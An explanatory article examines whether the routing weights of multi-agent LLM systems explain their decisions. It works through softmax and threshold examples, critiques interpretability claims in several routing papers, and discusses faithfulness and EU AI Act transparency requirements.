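# Can the routing weights of a multi-agent LLM system explain its decisions?

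## How does a multi-agent LLM system use routing weights?

A multi-agent LLM system is a program that divides a task among several large language models (LLMs), which are neural networks trained on text to predict what comes next. Each model, called an agent, has a specialised job, such as searching the web or checking a calculation. Some agents are instead smaller networks with a single purpose, such as classifying images. Many of these systems also have a router, a component that gives each agent a score, called its routing weight, for each input.

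Developers often publish the weights as an explanation of how the system reached its decision. "Decision" can mean either the router's choice of agents or the system's final answer. A weight can affect one, both or neither, depending on how the program uses it.

### From the question to the answer

A hypothetical system has a law agent, an arithmetic agent and a search agent. A tenant asks whether a landlord may demand a deposit of 3,000 euros when the rent is 900 euros a month. The router converts the question into a list of numbers that represents its meaning and uses that list to compute one raw score per agent: 2 for law, 1 for arithmetic and 0 for search. A rule then selects agents based on their scores, in this case the two with the highest. The law agent reports that deposits may not exceed three months' rent, and the arithmetic agent reports that 3,000 euros is 3.33 months' rent.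 An aggregator, often another LLM but sometimes only a count of votes, combines the reports into the final answer that the landlord may not demand this deposit because the limit is 2,700 euros.

*LLMRouter* (Feng, Yu and colleagues, 2026), a software library with more than 16 routers, separates the scoring function from the decision rule. The same scores can lead to different choices under different rules, so anyone interpreting the weights also needs to know the rule.

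### How scores become weights

The most common conversion is the softmax, which takes the exponential of each score and divides it by the total:

wᵢ = exp(sᵢ) / (exp(s₁) + exp(s₂) + exp(s₃))

For scores of 2, 1 and 0, the exponentials are 7.39, 2.72 and 1, which add up to 11.11. The law agent's weight is therefore 7.39 / 11.11, or 0.67. Softmax weights always sum to one, so one agent's weight can rise only if at least one other agent's weight falls.

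A sigmoid converts each score without reference to the others:

wᵢ = 1 / (1 + exp(−sᵢ))

Here every weight lies between 0 and 1, but the weights can add up to anything from 0 to the number of agents. All three agents can have a high weight at once, or none.

| Agent | Raw score | Softmax | Sigmoid | Softmax over the top two | Sigmoid above 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Law | 2 | 0.67 | 0.88 | 0.73 | on |
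| Arithmetic | 1 | 0.24 | 0.73 | 0.27 | on |
| Search | 0 | 0.09 | 0.50 | 0 | off |

If the search agent's score rises from 0 to 2 and the other two scores stay the same, the law agent's softmax weight drops from 0.67 to 0.42, while its sigmoid weight remains 0.88. The softmax also discards the overall level of the scores. Scores of −3, −4 and −5 produce the same softmax weights as 2, 1 and 0, but their sigmoid weights are only 0.05, 0.02 and 0.01. An agent with a softmax weight of 0.67 can therefore have a high or low score from the router.

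Some routers divide the scores by a constant, the temperature, before taking the exponentials. The law agent's softmax weight is 0.87 at a temperature of 0.5 and 0.51 at a temperature of 2. The developer sets the temperature, which changes the apparent confidence but not the ranking.

Top-k selection keeps the k agents with the highest scores and gives the rest a weight of zero. *Towards a Statistical Understanding of Mixture-of-Experts* (He, Yang and colleagues, 2026) applies the softmax only to the selected scores, as in the table's fifth column. *Toward Structural Multimodal Representations* (2026) has a formula that applies the softmax to all candidates, then keeps the largest values, which would give the law agent a weight of 0.67 instead of 0.73.

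A threshold lets the number of agents vary. In its simple form, an agent runs if its own weight exceeds a fixed value α. A cumulative threshold works on the ranked list: the system adds up the weights from the top and stops as soon as the total passes a value τ. The number of active agents is then

t = the smallest r for which w₍₁₎ + w₍₂₎ + … + w₍ᵣ₎ > τ

where w₍₁₎ is the largest weight, w₍₂₎ the next, and so on. With the softmax weights above and τ = 0.8, the law agent's 0.67 falls short, the arithmetic agent brings the total to 0.91, and the search agent stays off.

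### What a weight does to the computation

*Difficulty-Aware Agentic Orchestration for Query-Specific Multi-Agent Workflows* (Su, Lan and colleagues, 2026) presents DAAO, a system that uses scores to switch agents on or off. Each agent is a working method, such as step-by-step reasoning or debate, paired with a language model. DAAO arranges the agents in layers and uses more layers for questions it rates as harder. In each layer, a small network scores the candidate methods, and a cumulative threshold determines which ones run.

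Once the system has applied the threshold, the size of a score has no further effect. If the threshold for a single agent is 0.5, an agent with a weight of 0.55 runs and its report goes forward in full, just as it would with a weight of 0.95. In DAAO's formulas, the network's input for scoring the next layer includes an unweighted sum over the methods already chosen, so a method that barely passed counts as much as the top-ranked one.

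With a cumulative threshold, whether an agent runs also depends on the other agents' scores. The paper describes the rule as activating more methods when overall confidence is higher, but the formula activates fewer when all the scores rise together. At τ = 0.8, scores of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7 activate one method, and scores of 0.3, 0.3 and 0.3 activate all three. The method with 0.8 is idle in the first case and the methods with 0.3 run in the second, so the weight alone does not show whether an agent took part.

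**Multiplying outputs in a sum.** A language model produces text in small units called tokens, and before each one it assigns a raw score, or logit, to every token in its vocabulary. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *DLLG*, run several specialised LLMs side by side, for mathematics and for programming among others, and add up their logits:

combined logits = w₁ × logits₁ + w₂ × logits₂ + w₃ × logits₃

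The weights come from sigmoids, so they need not sum to one, and a small gating network recomputes them at every token. Each weight directly multiplies its model's logits, which is the most direct way a weight can affect an answer, but the effect also depends on the logits. Suppose three models have weights of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.2, and their logits are 2.0, 0.0 and 1.0 for the token "7" and 1.8, 4.0 and 1.0 for the token "8". The weighted sums are 2.0 for "7" and 4.22 for "8", so "8" wins, although the model with the largest weight slightly favoured "7". A 500-token answer from three models involves 1,500 weights, so a single figure per model can only be an average, which loses information about individual tokens.

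Weighted voting is a coarser sum of the same kind. In *AgentRouter*, Zhang, Shi and colleagues (2025) let each agent answer the question and count its vote in proportion to its softmax weight. They write that the router's distribution "directly governs" how much influence each agent has. This is true of the size of an agent's vote, but not always of its effect on the answer. If an agent with a weight of 0.45 votes for one answer and agents with 0.30 and 0.25 vote for another, the second answer wins by 0.55 to 0.45, and the vote of the agent with the highest weight doesn't change the result. The system picks the answer with the larger total, so a margin of 0.02 has the same result as a margin of 0.9.

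*CERA-MoA* (Jiang, He and Fang, 2026) uses the same "familiarity" score first to select which agents run, through a cumulative threshold, and then to weight each agent's vote. For open-ended tasks, the agents don't vote, and the system returns the answer of the agent with the highest score.

**The program can also write the weights into the prompt of an aggregator LLM**, next to the reports. *The Gaining Paths to Investment Success* (Pei, Liu and colleagues, 2025) does this in its system for venture-capital forecasts. The aggregator receives the exact numbers, but no formula determines how they affect its answer. If the law agent's weight changes from 0.67 to 0.37 in the prompt, the answer may change a lot, a little or not at all, and finding out which requires an experiment.

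**Choosing who acts next.** In other systems, the agents take turns, and the router scores them again before each turn. *TRINITY* (Xu, Sun and colleagues, 2025) uses a very small language model, with about 0.6 billion parameters, and attaches a small scoring layer to it. At each turn, this layer takes the model's internal representation of the conversation so far and gives one score to each of seven LLMs and one to each of three jobs the chosen LLM could do: planning, carrying out a step, or verifying. The system adds the chosen LLM's message to the transcript and repeats the cycle until a verifier accepts the solution or it reaches the turn limit, which was five in the experiments.

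At each turn, the system uses the weights to choose one agent. If it always picks the agent with the highest weight, then weights of 0.40, 0.35 and 0.25 lead to the same choice as 0.98, 0.01 and 0.01. *Multi-Agent Collaboration via Evolving Orchestration* (Dang, Qian and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that instead draws the next agent at random, using the weights as probabilities. With the first set of weights, the top-ranked agent would then act only 40% of the time. The order in which agents act also affects later weights, because the router computes them from the transcript, which changes with every message. Reconstructing such a run requires the weights and the name of the agent that acted at every turn.

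### What the training makes a score estimate

Developers train a router for a particular target, which determines what its weights estimate. A weight of 0.8 therefore doesn't necessarily mean that an agent is 80% relevant.

Some developers train the router on the final result. Xu and colleagues give their router a reward of 1 if the run ends in a correct answer and 0 otherwise. They start from one set of parameters, try many small random variations, and average the more successful ones into the next starting point. They chose this evolutionary method because each parameter had only a tiny effect on the reward, too small for the usual step-by-step reinforcement learning to detect through the noise. A high score means that choosing this agent at this point was part of a pattern of choices that did well overall. It is not a calibrated probability that the agent is right, and the reward does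 not isolate any one agent's contribution.

The target often accounts for resource use too. Dang and colleagues subtract a penalty for computation from the reward for answer quality, and Su and colleagues optimise a similar difference. In both systems, an agent may get a low weight because it uses too many resources for what it adds, even if its report would have helped.

Other routers learn from how each agent performs alone. Li and colleagues label every model 1 or 0 on each training question, according to whether its own complete response was correct, and train the gating network to bring the weights close to those labels:

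loss = average over tokens of the sum over models of (weight − label)²

The weight that minimises this error is the probability that the model, working alone, would answer correctly, given what the gating network can see. This meaning is clear, but it differs from how useful the model is to the group. Two models with identical skills both get high weights, even if the second adds nothing to the first. Zhang and colleagues also use solo performance, but relative to the other agents. They score each agent's answer by its overlap with the reference answer, turn the scores into shares with a softmax, and train the router to reproduce the shares. If three agents get the same score, the target is a third each, whether that score is 0.1 or 0.9. Jiang and colleagues likewise compare an agent's reward with the average reward of the agents that ran on the same question.

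The target can also come from records or from another model. *Training the Orchestrator* (2026), on systems that write and repair formal plans, collects runs that ended in a valid plan and treats every agent choice in them as correct. The resulting score estimates which agent successful runs tended to call in a similar state, even if some of those calls were unnecessary. When the labels come from another model, the score estimates that model's verdicts. *Commander-GPT* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025), for example, uses yes-or-no verdicts from GPT-4o as labels.

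A routing weight can also be a prediction learned from preference data. *RouteLLM* (2024), an early and influential router, chooses between a strong, expensive model and a weak, cheap one by estimating the probability that the strong model's answer to a question would win a comparison. According to *How Robust Are Router-LLMs?* (2025), it was trained on 80,000 comparisons from Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote between two models' answers, and 120,000 synthetic examples. The router uses the strong model if the probability is above a cost threshold, which reflects the operator's budget. If the probability is 0.62, the router chooses the strong model at a threshold of 0.5 and the weak one at 0.7. Explaining the choice therefore requires both the estimate for the question and the threshold.

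Some systems don't train a router. In Microsoft's *Selector Group Chat*, a general-purpose LLM receives the agents' names, short descriptions and the conversation so far, and replies with the name of the next speaker, so there is no routing weight to display. By default, the software also prevents the same agent from speaking twice in a row, so a choice may partly reflect that rule. Microsoft's *Group Chat*, a pattern in a related framework, can also have agents take turns in a fixed order.

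A prompted router relies only on the descriptions and its general knowledge, which seems to be its main weakness. *Agent-as-a-Router* (2026) tested Claude Sonnet 4.6 as a router on 2,919 tasks, most of which involved picking the right model for a programming job. It scored 41.41 when it saw only the task and 47.74 when it also saw statistics on the candidate models' past performance. *Learning Agent Routing From Early Experience* (2026) gives the router such information without training, by retrieving similar past cases with their outputs and running times.

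### Attention weights and mixture-of-experts models

Two older mechanisms inside single neural networks use nearly the same mathematics, and much of the reasoning about routing weights borrows from them.

Attention is the step in which a language model combines information from different parts of its input. For the token at hand the network computes a query vector, and for each token it may draw on, a key vector and a value vector. It multiplies the query with each key, scales the results and applies a softmax. The outcome is a set of attention weights that sum to one, and the network uses them to average the value vectors:

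output = a₁ × value₁ + a₂ × value₂ + … + aₙ × valueₙ

Attention uses the same softmax and weighted sum as the routing formulas above, but its weights apply to different things. An attention weight belongs to a position in the input, and a large model computes many sets of these weights for every token, in parallel and in successive layers. A routing weight belongs to a whole agent with a named job, and the agent's output is usually text, which can't be multiplied by a number. The two mechanisms can also be combined. In *Disentangling Intrinsic Importance from Emergent Structure in Multi-Expert Orchestration*, Ghosh, Nath and colleagues (2026) compute queries and keys from the first 30 tokens of each agent's output and apply the attention formula between agents. They use the resulting weights to guide which agents to call and in what order, not to average values.

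A mixture-of-experts model is a single neural network in which a router sends each token to a few of many sub-networks, called experts. The network can therefore have far more parameters than it uses on any one token. He and colleagues write its output as the sum of the experts' outputs, each multiplied by its routing weight. The weights come from a softmax over either all experts or the top k. *Differentiable Mixture-of-Agents Incentivizes Swarm Intelligence of Large Language Models* (2026) copies this structure for agents, with a trainable router that activates only some of them at each step.

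Routing among agents only partly resembles routing in a mixture-of-experts model. Developers usually train the experts and their router together, so an expert's speciality emerges in training and may not match any job a person could name. Most agents are finished models with jobs that a developer wrote down in advance. Jiang and colleagues add that a mixture-of-experts router handles internal representations token by token, while an agent router handles whole questions and their meaning. An expert's output is also a vector, so multiplying it by the weight is well defined. For agents, this is true only in special designs like that of Li and colleagues.

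Some mixture-of-experts models also contain shared experts, which process every token and have no routing weight. He and colleagues' formula adds the shared experts' outputs directly to the sum, so the routing weights cover only part of what the network computes. Similarly, an aggregator LLM has no routing weight, yet it writes the final answer and can draw on knowledge that appears in none of the reports.

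## Why are routing weights offered as evidence of transparency?

Developers of multi-agent systems have to explain them to customers, auditors and colleagues looking for bugs. Routing weights are an obvious thing to show because the router has already computed them and each one belongs to a named agent. There are good reasons to publish the weights, but some developers also use them to support claims about the final answer, and those claims need other evidence.

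### The case for the weights

A routing weight comes from the run itself, and in most designs the program used that number to select an agent, count its vote or multiply its output. By contrast, when an operator asks a language model to explain its answer, the model writes a new text afterwards, which may have little to do with how the answer came about. The method in *Explainable Model Routing for Agentic Workflows* (2026) also draws on the run, using the router's intermediate computations to explain why a question went to a particular model. The paper calls these explanations faithful, meaning that they reflect what produced the decision, which here is the choice of model. Without them, the paper argues, developers must trust the router blindly, check every choice by hand or send everything to the most expensive model.

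Storing the weights also takes almost no resources, since there are only three numbers per question. A removal test, which reruns the system without one agent, needs at least one extra run for each agent.

Routing weights are also easy to read because they refer to agents with named roles, whereas explanations of a single neural network often refer to thousands of tokens or to internal units that have no name. Commander-GPT, for example, detects sarcasm using separate agents for tasks such as context modelling and sentiment analysis. Someone who has never trained a neural network can understand that the router gave the sentiment agent a high score.

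Finally, a developer can log the weights as the system runs, which matters because an auditor can't rely on repeating a run months later. *The Knowledge Layer Model (KLM)* (Ozturk and Aydiner, 2026) proposes a standard for the records that accompany AI answers and concludes that an audit has to rest on a record made at the time. It cites an experiment in which a model received the same prompt 1,000 times, with random sampling switched off, and still produced 80 different completions.

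Such a record can help locate a fault. Suppose the system from the tenancy example wrongly answers that the landlord may demand 3,000 euros. If the log shows high weights for the law and arithmetic agents, and both ran, the router probably worked correctly and the mistake is in an agent's report or in the aggregator. If the log shows that the search agent had the highest weight and the law agent was switched off, the router is the first component to check. Neither diagnosis depends on the weights measuring how much an agent contributed to the answer.

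### Coefficients in one predictor, advice in another

Pei and colleagues make a stronger claim for their system, MIRAGE-VC, which predicts whether a start-up that has just raised its first money will raise a Series A round, the next stage of venture funding, within a year. Three agents study different evidence. One compares the start-up with similar companies, another examines the lead investor's record, and the third follows chains of investments that connect the start-up to other firms. All three use OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo, and each returns a yes-or-no prediction with a written analysis.

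A small network called the gate then weighs the analyses. A text encoder first turns each analysis into a vector rᵢ, a list of 384 numbers. Another vector, a, describes the company's industry, stage and region. The gate scores each analysis in the light of the company:

sᵢ = g(rᵢ, a)

A softmax turns the three scores into weights. These multiply the vectors, and a second small network, h, turns the sum into a probability of success:

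r = w₁r₁ + w₂r₂ + w₃r₃

p = σ(h(r, a))

Here σ is the sigmoid function. Pei and colleagues train both networks on companies whose outcome y they know, with y = 1 for success and 0 for failure, by minimising

loss = −y log p − (1 − y) log(1 − p)

This loss is small when p is close to the true outcome, so the gate learns weights that help h predict success. (The appendix describes a slightly different gate, with an attention step before the scoring.) The paper concludes that the weights are an "explicit, per-instance attribution" of how much each perspective contributes to the final verdict.

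For p, the claim is partly right. The weights are coefficients in the formula, and changing them changes r. But as in a weighted sum of logits, the effect of an analysis depends on its vector as well as its weight, so an analysis with a small weight can still change p the most. The company description a also enters h directly, so part of what determines p doesn't pass through the weights.

The larger problem is that the verdict comes from a manager agent, again GPT-3.5 Turbo, rather than from p. The manager receives the company profile, the three predictions, the three analyses and the weights, all as text. According to the paper's appendix, the gate supplies only the weights once the system is in use, and p is no longer used.

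That prompt introduces the weights as "advice" and describes them as the "historical importance" of the three perspectives. The word "historical" is misleading, because the gate has computed the weights for this particular company from analyses the agents have just written. The prompt also contains no instruction on how closely to follow the weights, so the manager can ignore them. The gate was trained without the manager's verdicts, so its weights suit a predictor that no longer makes the decision.

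Pei and colleagues tested the complete system on 2,510 start-ups, 533 of which succeeded, then removed or replaced one part at a time. Precision is the share of predicted successes that came true. F1 combines precision with recall, the share of actual successes the system found.

| Version of MIRAGE-VC | Precision (%) | F1 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Complete system | 24.32 | 36.54 |
| Fixed weights instead of the gate | 24.05 | 35.94 |
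| No similar companies | 23.45 | 35.54 |
| No investor analysis | 23.32 | 35.43 |
| No investment chains | 23.01 | 34.06 |

Replacing the gate with fixed weights lowered F1 by 0.60 points. The figures are averages over five runs, but the paper doesn't report how much the runs varied, so the difference could be noise. If it is real, the weights affect the manager's verdicts in at least some cases, and weights tailored to the company work slightly better than fixed ones. But the comparison doesn't establish that an analysis with a weight of 0.6 influenced a verdict more than one with 0.3, because it changed only the weights, not the analyses.

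The last three rows come closer to measuring contribution, because they show the effect of removing each source of evidence. Removing the investment chains lowers the score by 2.48 points, more than twice the loss from removing either of the other two sources. Pei and colleagues don't compare these losses with the average weights, which would have been an easy first check. But even a perfect match would only support a claim about the dataset as a whole, and the paper's claim is about each company.

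Another test replaced the learned weights with random ones, and F1 fell from 35.13 to 19.49. This test appears to concern the gate's own predictor, where the weights are coefficients, so randomizing them should hurt performance. The informative test would put random weights into the manager's prompt and count how many verdicts change, but the paper doesn't report one.

In the paper's worked example of interpretability, all three analysts predict that WhatsApp will succeed, and the manager agrees, citing the investor network, the fate of similar companies and the lead investor's record. The example contains no weights, so any insight comes from the written analyses. These may not be faithful either, since GPT-3.5's training data run to September 2021 and probably include WhatsApp's sale to Facebook in 2014.

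### Preferences learned from earlier runs

*Efficient and Interpretable Multi-Agent LLM Routing via Ant Colony Optimization* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) makes a more modest claim. It presents its system, AMRO-S, as a transparent alternative to black-box routers. It says the system provides "traceable routing evidence", so the claim is about the path a question takes through the agents.

Ant colony optimisation is a search method modelled on how ants find food. Ants leave a chemical called pheromone on the ground, and other ants prefer trails with more of it, so good routes attract more ants. In AMRO-S, a question passes through collection, analysis and solution stages. Each stage offers several agents, each a language model with a fixed role or method. The system stores a pheromone value for every step from an agent in one stage to an agent in the next, with separate tables for mathematics,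 programming and general reasoning. When a question arrives, a small language model estimates how much the question belongs to each type, and the system blends the three tables in those proportions.

Pheromone is only part of the routing rule. The probability of moving from agent i to agent j is

pᵢⱼ = τᵢⱼ^α × ηⱼ^β / (sum of the same product over all available agents)

where τᵢⱼ is the blended pheromone value and ηⱼ combines agent j's measured ability with its current load and response time. The constants α and β set the importance of each factor. Suppose both constants are 1 and two agents have pheromone values of 0.6 and 0.4. If the first is busy and has an η of 0.3, while the second has 0.9, the products are 0.18 and 0.36. The system then picks the second agent two times out of three, although it has less pheromone. It also excludes overloaded agents altogether and makes a small share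 of its choices completely at random.

A high pheromone value also has a mixed meaning. During the initial training, a path gains more pheromone when its answers are correct. Once the system is in use, an LLM acting as a judge accepts or rejects a sample of the answers. Accepted paths then gain pheromone according to how fast and cheap they were:

new value = (1 − ρ) × old value + w × Q / (cost + ε)

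Here ρ is the rate at which old pheromone evaporates, w is the question's share in the task type, Q is a constant, and ε is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. If two paths pass the judge's check, the cheaper one gains more pheromone. A path that the system uses often also has more chances to gain pheromone.

The evidence for interpretability is a figure with three heatmaps of the pheromone values after training, one for each task type. Wang and colleagues interpret them by eye. In programming, the strong values cluster on a few steps in the later stages, which they attribute to the need for exact syntax in the final code. In mathematics, they see early stages that favour agents good at breaking down a problem and later stages that favour precise calculation. The pattern for general reasoning is more even.

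These readings are plausible, but a different pattern would have been just as easy to explain. If the strong values for programming had clustered in the first stage, one could have said that good code depends on planning. To test the interpretation, one could block the strongest late steps and check whether programming accuracy falls more than it does when equally strong early steps are blocked. Wang and colleagues didn't run such a test. They did compare the full system, which averaged 87.83 over five benchmarks, with one that picks paths at random, which averaged 79.64. The choice of path therefore affects accuracy, but the comparison doesn't confirm their explanation of why certain paths work.

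The heatmaps still show values that the router uses, and an engineer could use them to spot an agent that never receives any work. But to explain the path of one question, the engineer would also need the blend of task types, the load and response times at that moment, and a record of whether the choice was random.

### A router whose developers reject the causal claim

Ozturk and Aydiner take the opposite position about their own router, which assigns weights to 15 modules. Each module is a small set of parameters added to a single language model, Qwen3-8B, for one subject area. To test the router, they averaged the weights over each input text and checked whether the module with the largest average matched the text's subject. It did in 137 of 150 cases (91.3%).

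They then limit what anyone may infer from the weights. A weight describes how the router divides its allocation among the modules. It does not measure how much a module contributed to the facts in an answer or show that the answer causally relied on that module. An audit record may include the weights, but "without presenting the weights as a causal explanation". The benchmark illustrates why, because it scores the router without generating any answers, so a router could get a perfect result while the modules had no useful effect.

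This is a rule for interpretation, and the paper reports no experiment in which the weights differ from the real contributions. The modules are also parts of one model rather than agents. The reasoning still seems to apply to agents, perhaps more strongly, because an agent's report usually has to pass through another LLM before it can affect the answer. The paper's caution is also somewhat more credible because both authors work for the organisation that develops the system, which would have benefited from a bolder claim.

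Another of their experiments, on a different model, does show selection without influence. The software selected source texts that contained the answer to a question, but in 118 of 221 cases it cut off the relevant passage before the text reached the model. After a repair, the passage reached the model in all 221 cases. The same fault could occur in a multi-agent system if the agents' reports are too long for the aggregator's input. The agent with the highest weight could run correctly and write a good report that the aggregator never receives.

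Ozturk and Aydiner require an intervention to support claims about reliance. In a small trial, they changed a value in a source document, and the answer changed with it in all five cases. They call this a partial observation because they had not completed the full test protocol.

### Four claims of rising strength

Much of the disagreement comes from using one word, "transparent", for claims that need different evidence.

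| Claim | Evidence it needs |
|---|---|
| Which agents the system called | A log of the calls |
| What the router judged relevant | The weights, with the selection rule and the router's training target |
| Which agents shaped the answer | Runs in which someone removes or changes a report and compares the answers |
| Why the system gave this answer | The facts and steps that led to it, with tests that the answer depended on them |

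In the tenancy example, a log can show that the law and arithmetic agents ran, and the weights show that the router ranked the law agent first. But the aggregator may have applied the legal limit without using the law agent's report, in which case removing the report would not change the answer. If removing it did reverse the answer, the law agent would have shaped the outcome, but the tenant would still need the three-month limit and the calculation that applies it to understand why the landlord's demand is unlawful.

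The weights most directly show what the router treated as relevant. They don't always show which agents ran. In MIRAGE-VC all three analysts run for every company, whatever their weights, and in AMRO-S agents are drawn at random, so a log is needed to know the actual path. Wang and colleagues' evidence supports a claim about the router's general tendencies. Pei and colleagues claim to know which agents shaped the verdict, but their evidence shows only what the gate treated as useful for its own predictor. Ozturk and Aydiner claim that their router recognises the subject of a text, and their benchmark tests that claim.

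In some cases, European law requires more than routing information. Article 13 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk systems to be transparent enough for deployers, the organisations that use them, to interpret the output and use it appropriately. The Act leaves the technical means open, as Ozturk and Aydiner note, so routing weights could form part of the documentation. Under Article 86, people significantly affected by a decision based on a high-risk system can demand an explanation of the system's role in the decision process and of the main elements of the decision, as the lawyer Stanciu (2025) summarises it in *Zwischen Innovation und Verantwortung*. A rejected job applicant who received only a list of agents and weights would hardly learn those main elements. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) has since postponed Article 13 to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III of the Act,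 such as recruitment, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products covered by Annex I, such as medical devices. Article 86 keeps the general starting date of 2 August 2026, but it applies only to systems classified as high-risk, and the classification rules in Article 6 also start on the later dates. It is therefore unclear whether anyone can use the right before December 2027.

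## What would make a routing weight a genuine explanation?

A genuine explanation of a decision has to match how the system reached it. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) call an explanation faithful if it accurately reflects the reasoning process behind a model's output, and plausible if people find it convincing. An explanation can be one without the other. In their example, a judge sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation of it. If the explanation is plausible but unfaithful, the judge may rely on reasons that played no part in the prediction. Jacovi and Goldberg think this may be the worst case.

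### Why a convincing heatmap proves little

In the tenancy example, a heatmap with a bright square for the law agent looks right to anyone who knows that a question about deposits is a legal question, even if they know nothing about the system. The heatmap would look the same if the aggregator had ignored the law agent's report. Jacovi and Goldberg argue that people can't judge faithfulness by inspection, since anyone who understood the model well enough to do so wouldn't need the explanation. They also advise against comparing explanations with what people consider correct, because a faithful explanation has to cover the system's mistakes too. If the router sends the tenancy question to the arithmetic agent alone, a faithful heatmap will look strange.

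Even a useful explanation can be unfaithful. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random meaningful words when its output is correct and random punctuation marks when its output is wrong. Users would learn to trust the outputs with highlighted words and make better decisions, even though those words had nothing to do with the output.

*Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?* (Chaszczewicz, 2023) describes a related problem in real image classifiers, involving saliency maps, which colour each pixel by its estimated effect on the output. Adebayo and colleagues (2018) made these maps for properly trained networks, networks with random parameters and networks trained on random labels. Most methods produced maps that looked very similar in all three cases, and only two methods fully passed the tests. Even the map for a network that could do no better than guess showed a sensible-looking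 outline of a handwritten zero. Some numerical comparisons detected differences that were not visible, which is another reason not to rely on visual inspection.

Names such as "law agent" make a heatmap easier to read, but they don't guarantee that a component does the job in its name. *Does Role Specialization Matter for Explanation Faithfulness in Mixture-of-Experts?* (Kim, Babiker and colleagues, 2026) studies a model whose experts have assigned roles. For two kinds of data, such as images and text, the model has four experts: one for information found only in the images, one for information found only in the text, one for information found in both, and one for information that emerges only from combining them. In tests on artificial data for which the right expert was known, that expert received between 16% and 31% of the weight on average. Equal weights would have given it 25%, so the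 router did little to match the data to the right expert. Training the experts to represent the data in more distinct ways raised the right expert's share to between 27% and 42%.

Jacovi and Goldberg propose measuring how faithful an explanation is for a particular model and task, or for a particular group of inputs, instead of requiring perfect faithfulness. Every explanation simplifies, so a critic can always find an input for which it fails, and they call strictly faithful explanation a "unicorn". A developer might establish, for example, that routing weights track the agents' influence fairly well on arithmetic questions but not on legal ones, and then offer the weights as an explanation only for arithmetic.

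### Why the choice of agents and the answer need different explanations

For the choice of agents, the weight is the result of the router's computation. "The router chose the law agent because its weight was 0.67" describes only the last step, in which the selection rule turned the weights into a choice. It doesn't explain why the weight was 0.67 and not 0.2, which depends on the question's mention of a landlord and a deposit and on what the router learned in training. *RouterInterp* (2026) therefore treats routing in mixture-of-experts models as the thing to explain, and looks for features of the input that predict it. In these models, part of a weight may reflect a training penalty for uneven use of the experts rather than relevance to the input. Developers usually add this penalty because routers otherwise tend to use only a few experts.

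A routing weight can be a cause of the final answer, but never the only one, because the answer also depends on the reports' contents and on the aggregator.

Even a measure of influence doesn't necessarily make a good routing weight. *SHAP-Weighted Cross-Modal Expert Fusion for Emotion and Sentiment Recognition* (2026) presents a system that gives an expert more weight when the input features have a larger total effect on that expert's own prediction. The experiments showed that this signal can't be assumed reliable for routing. The results depended heavily on how the researchers reduced the feature effects to one number per expert.

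### The contribution is the weight times the output

Some systems combine the agents' outputs in a weighted sum, which makes the contribution of each agent easy to calculate:

y = w₁f₁ + w₂f₂ + … + wₙfₙ

Here fᵢ is agent i's output and wᵢ its weight. The agent's contribution to y is the product wᵢfᵢ, not wᵢ.

Suppose two agents answer a yes-or-no question and give their answers as log-odds, the natural logarithm of the ratio of the probability of "yes" to the probability of "no". A value of 0 means a 50% probability of "yes", positive values favour "yes", and negative values favour "no".

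| Agent | Weight | Output | Contribution | Output if A disagrees | Contribution if A disagrees |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.7 | +0.1 | +0.07 | −0.5 | −0.35 |
| B | 0.3 | +2.0 | +0.60 | +2.0 | +0.60 |
| Total | 1.0 | | +0.67 | | +0.25 |

In the first case, the total of 0.67 corresponds to a 66% probability of "yes". Agent B contributes 0.60 of that total, or about 90%, although A has more than twice B's weight. A heatmap of the weights would therefore wrongly highlight A.

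If A's output is −0.5 instead, A lowers the probability of "yes" to 56%, but A's weight is still 0.7. A softmax or sigmoid weight can't be negative, so it can't show whether an agent supported or opposed the answer. Percentage shares also stop making sense here, because B's share of the total would be 240% and A's would be −140%.

Attention has the same structure, and researchers have measured both problems there. Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020), in *Attention is Not Only a Weight*, analysed BERT, an early language model, on 992 Wikipedia passages. BERT gives large attention weights to the marker that separates two paragraphs, but those weights multiply small vectors, so the marker contributes little. Weight and vector length had a rank correlation of −0.69 for this marker and −0.06 for ordinary words, so the large weights on the marker were the most misleading.

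Multiplying the weight by the length of the vector doesn't supply the missing sign, because a length is never negative. In *Rethinking Attention-Model Explainability through Faithfulness Violation Test*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2022) removed or masked the part of the input with the largest attention weight and checked whether the model became less confident in its prediction. Its confidence rose instead in 31% of cases for Yelp reviews, 28% for news articles and 40% for questions about images. In those cases, that part had counted against the prediction. Weight times vector length did about as badly as weight alone. Multiplying each weight by its gradient reduced such cases to between 2% and 6%. The gradient measures how the prediction would respond to a small change in that weight, and it can be negative.

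Engineers who shrink mixture-of-experts models face a related problem in choosing which experts to delete. *KEEP* (2026) describes the router's weights and how often an expert is used as poor indicators of its contribution on their own. Lasby, Lazarevich and colleagues (2025), in *REAP the Experts*, multiply the weight by the size of the expert's output, and their method beat other deletion methods on text-generation tasks. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *How to Score Experts for One-Shot MoE Expert Pruning*, got better overall results across 16 benchmarks using only the average size of an expert's output, without the weight. The weights were more helpful for preserving a particular skill, such as programming. Finding experts that are useful across many tasks is different from explaining one answer, but if weights measured contribution well, leaving them out should not have improved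 results much.

An agent's contribution also differs from the effect of removing it. If A drops out in the first case above and the softmax gives all the weight to B, the total rises from 0.67 to 2.0 and the probability of "yes" from 66% to 88%. A's own contribution was positive, but removing A makes "yes" more likely because its weight moves to B, which is more confident. Liu, Zhang and colleagues write the effect of removing an expert as its weighted output plus a term for this redistribution. In four models, they compared the experts ranked least important by the full calculation with those ranked least important by weighted output alone. The two groups mostly overlapped by about 95%, so the redistribution rarely mattered for the ranking. But these models use six or eight experts per token, and the rankings add up the effects over about half a million tokens. With two agents and a single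 question, the redistribution can outweigh the removed agent's own contribution, as it does in the example above.

### When an LLM reads the reports

If the aggregator is an LLM, like the manager agent in MIRAGE-VC, the decomposition no longer applies because no fixed formula links a weight to the answer. One could still assume that each report has its own effect and that these effects add up, which Jacovi and Goldberg call the linearity assumption. They note that heatmaps depend on it.

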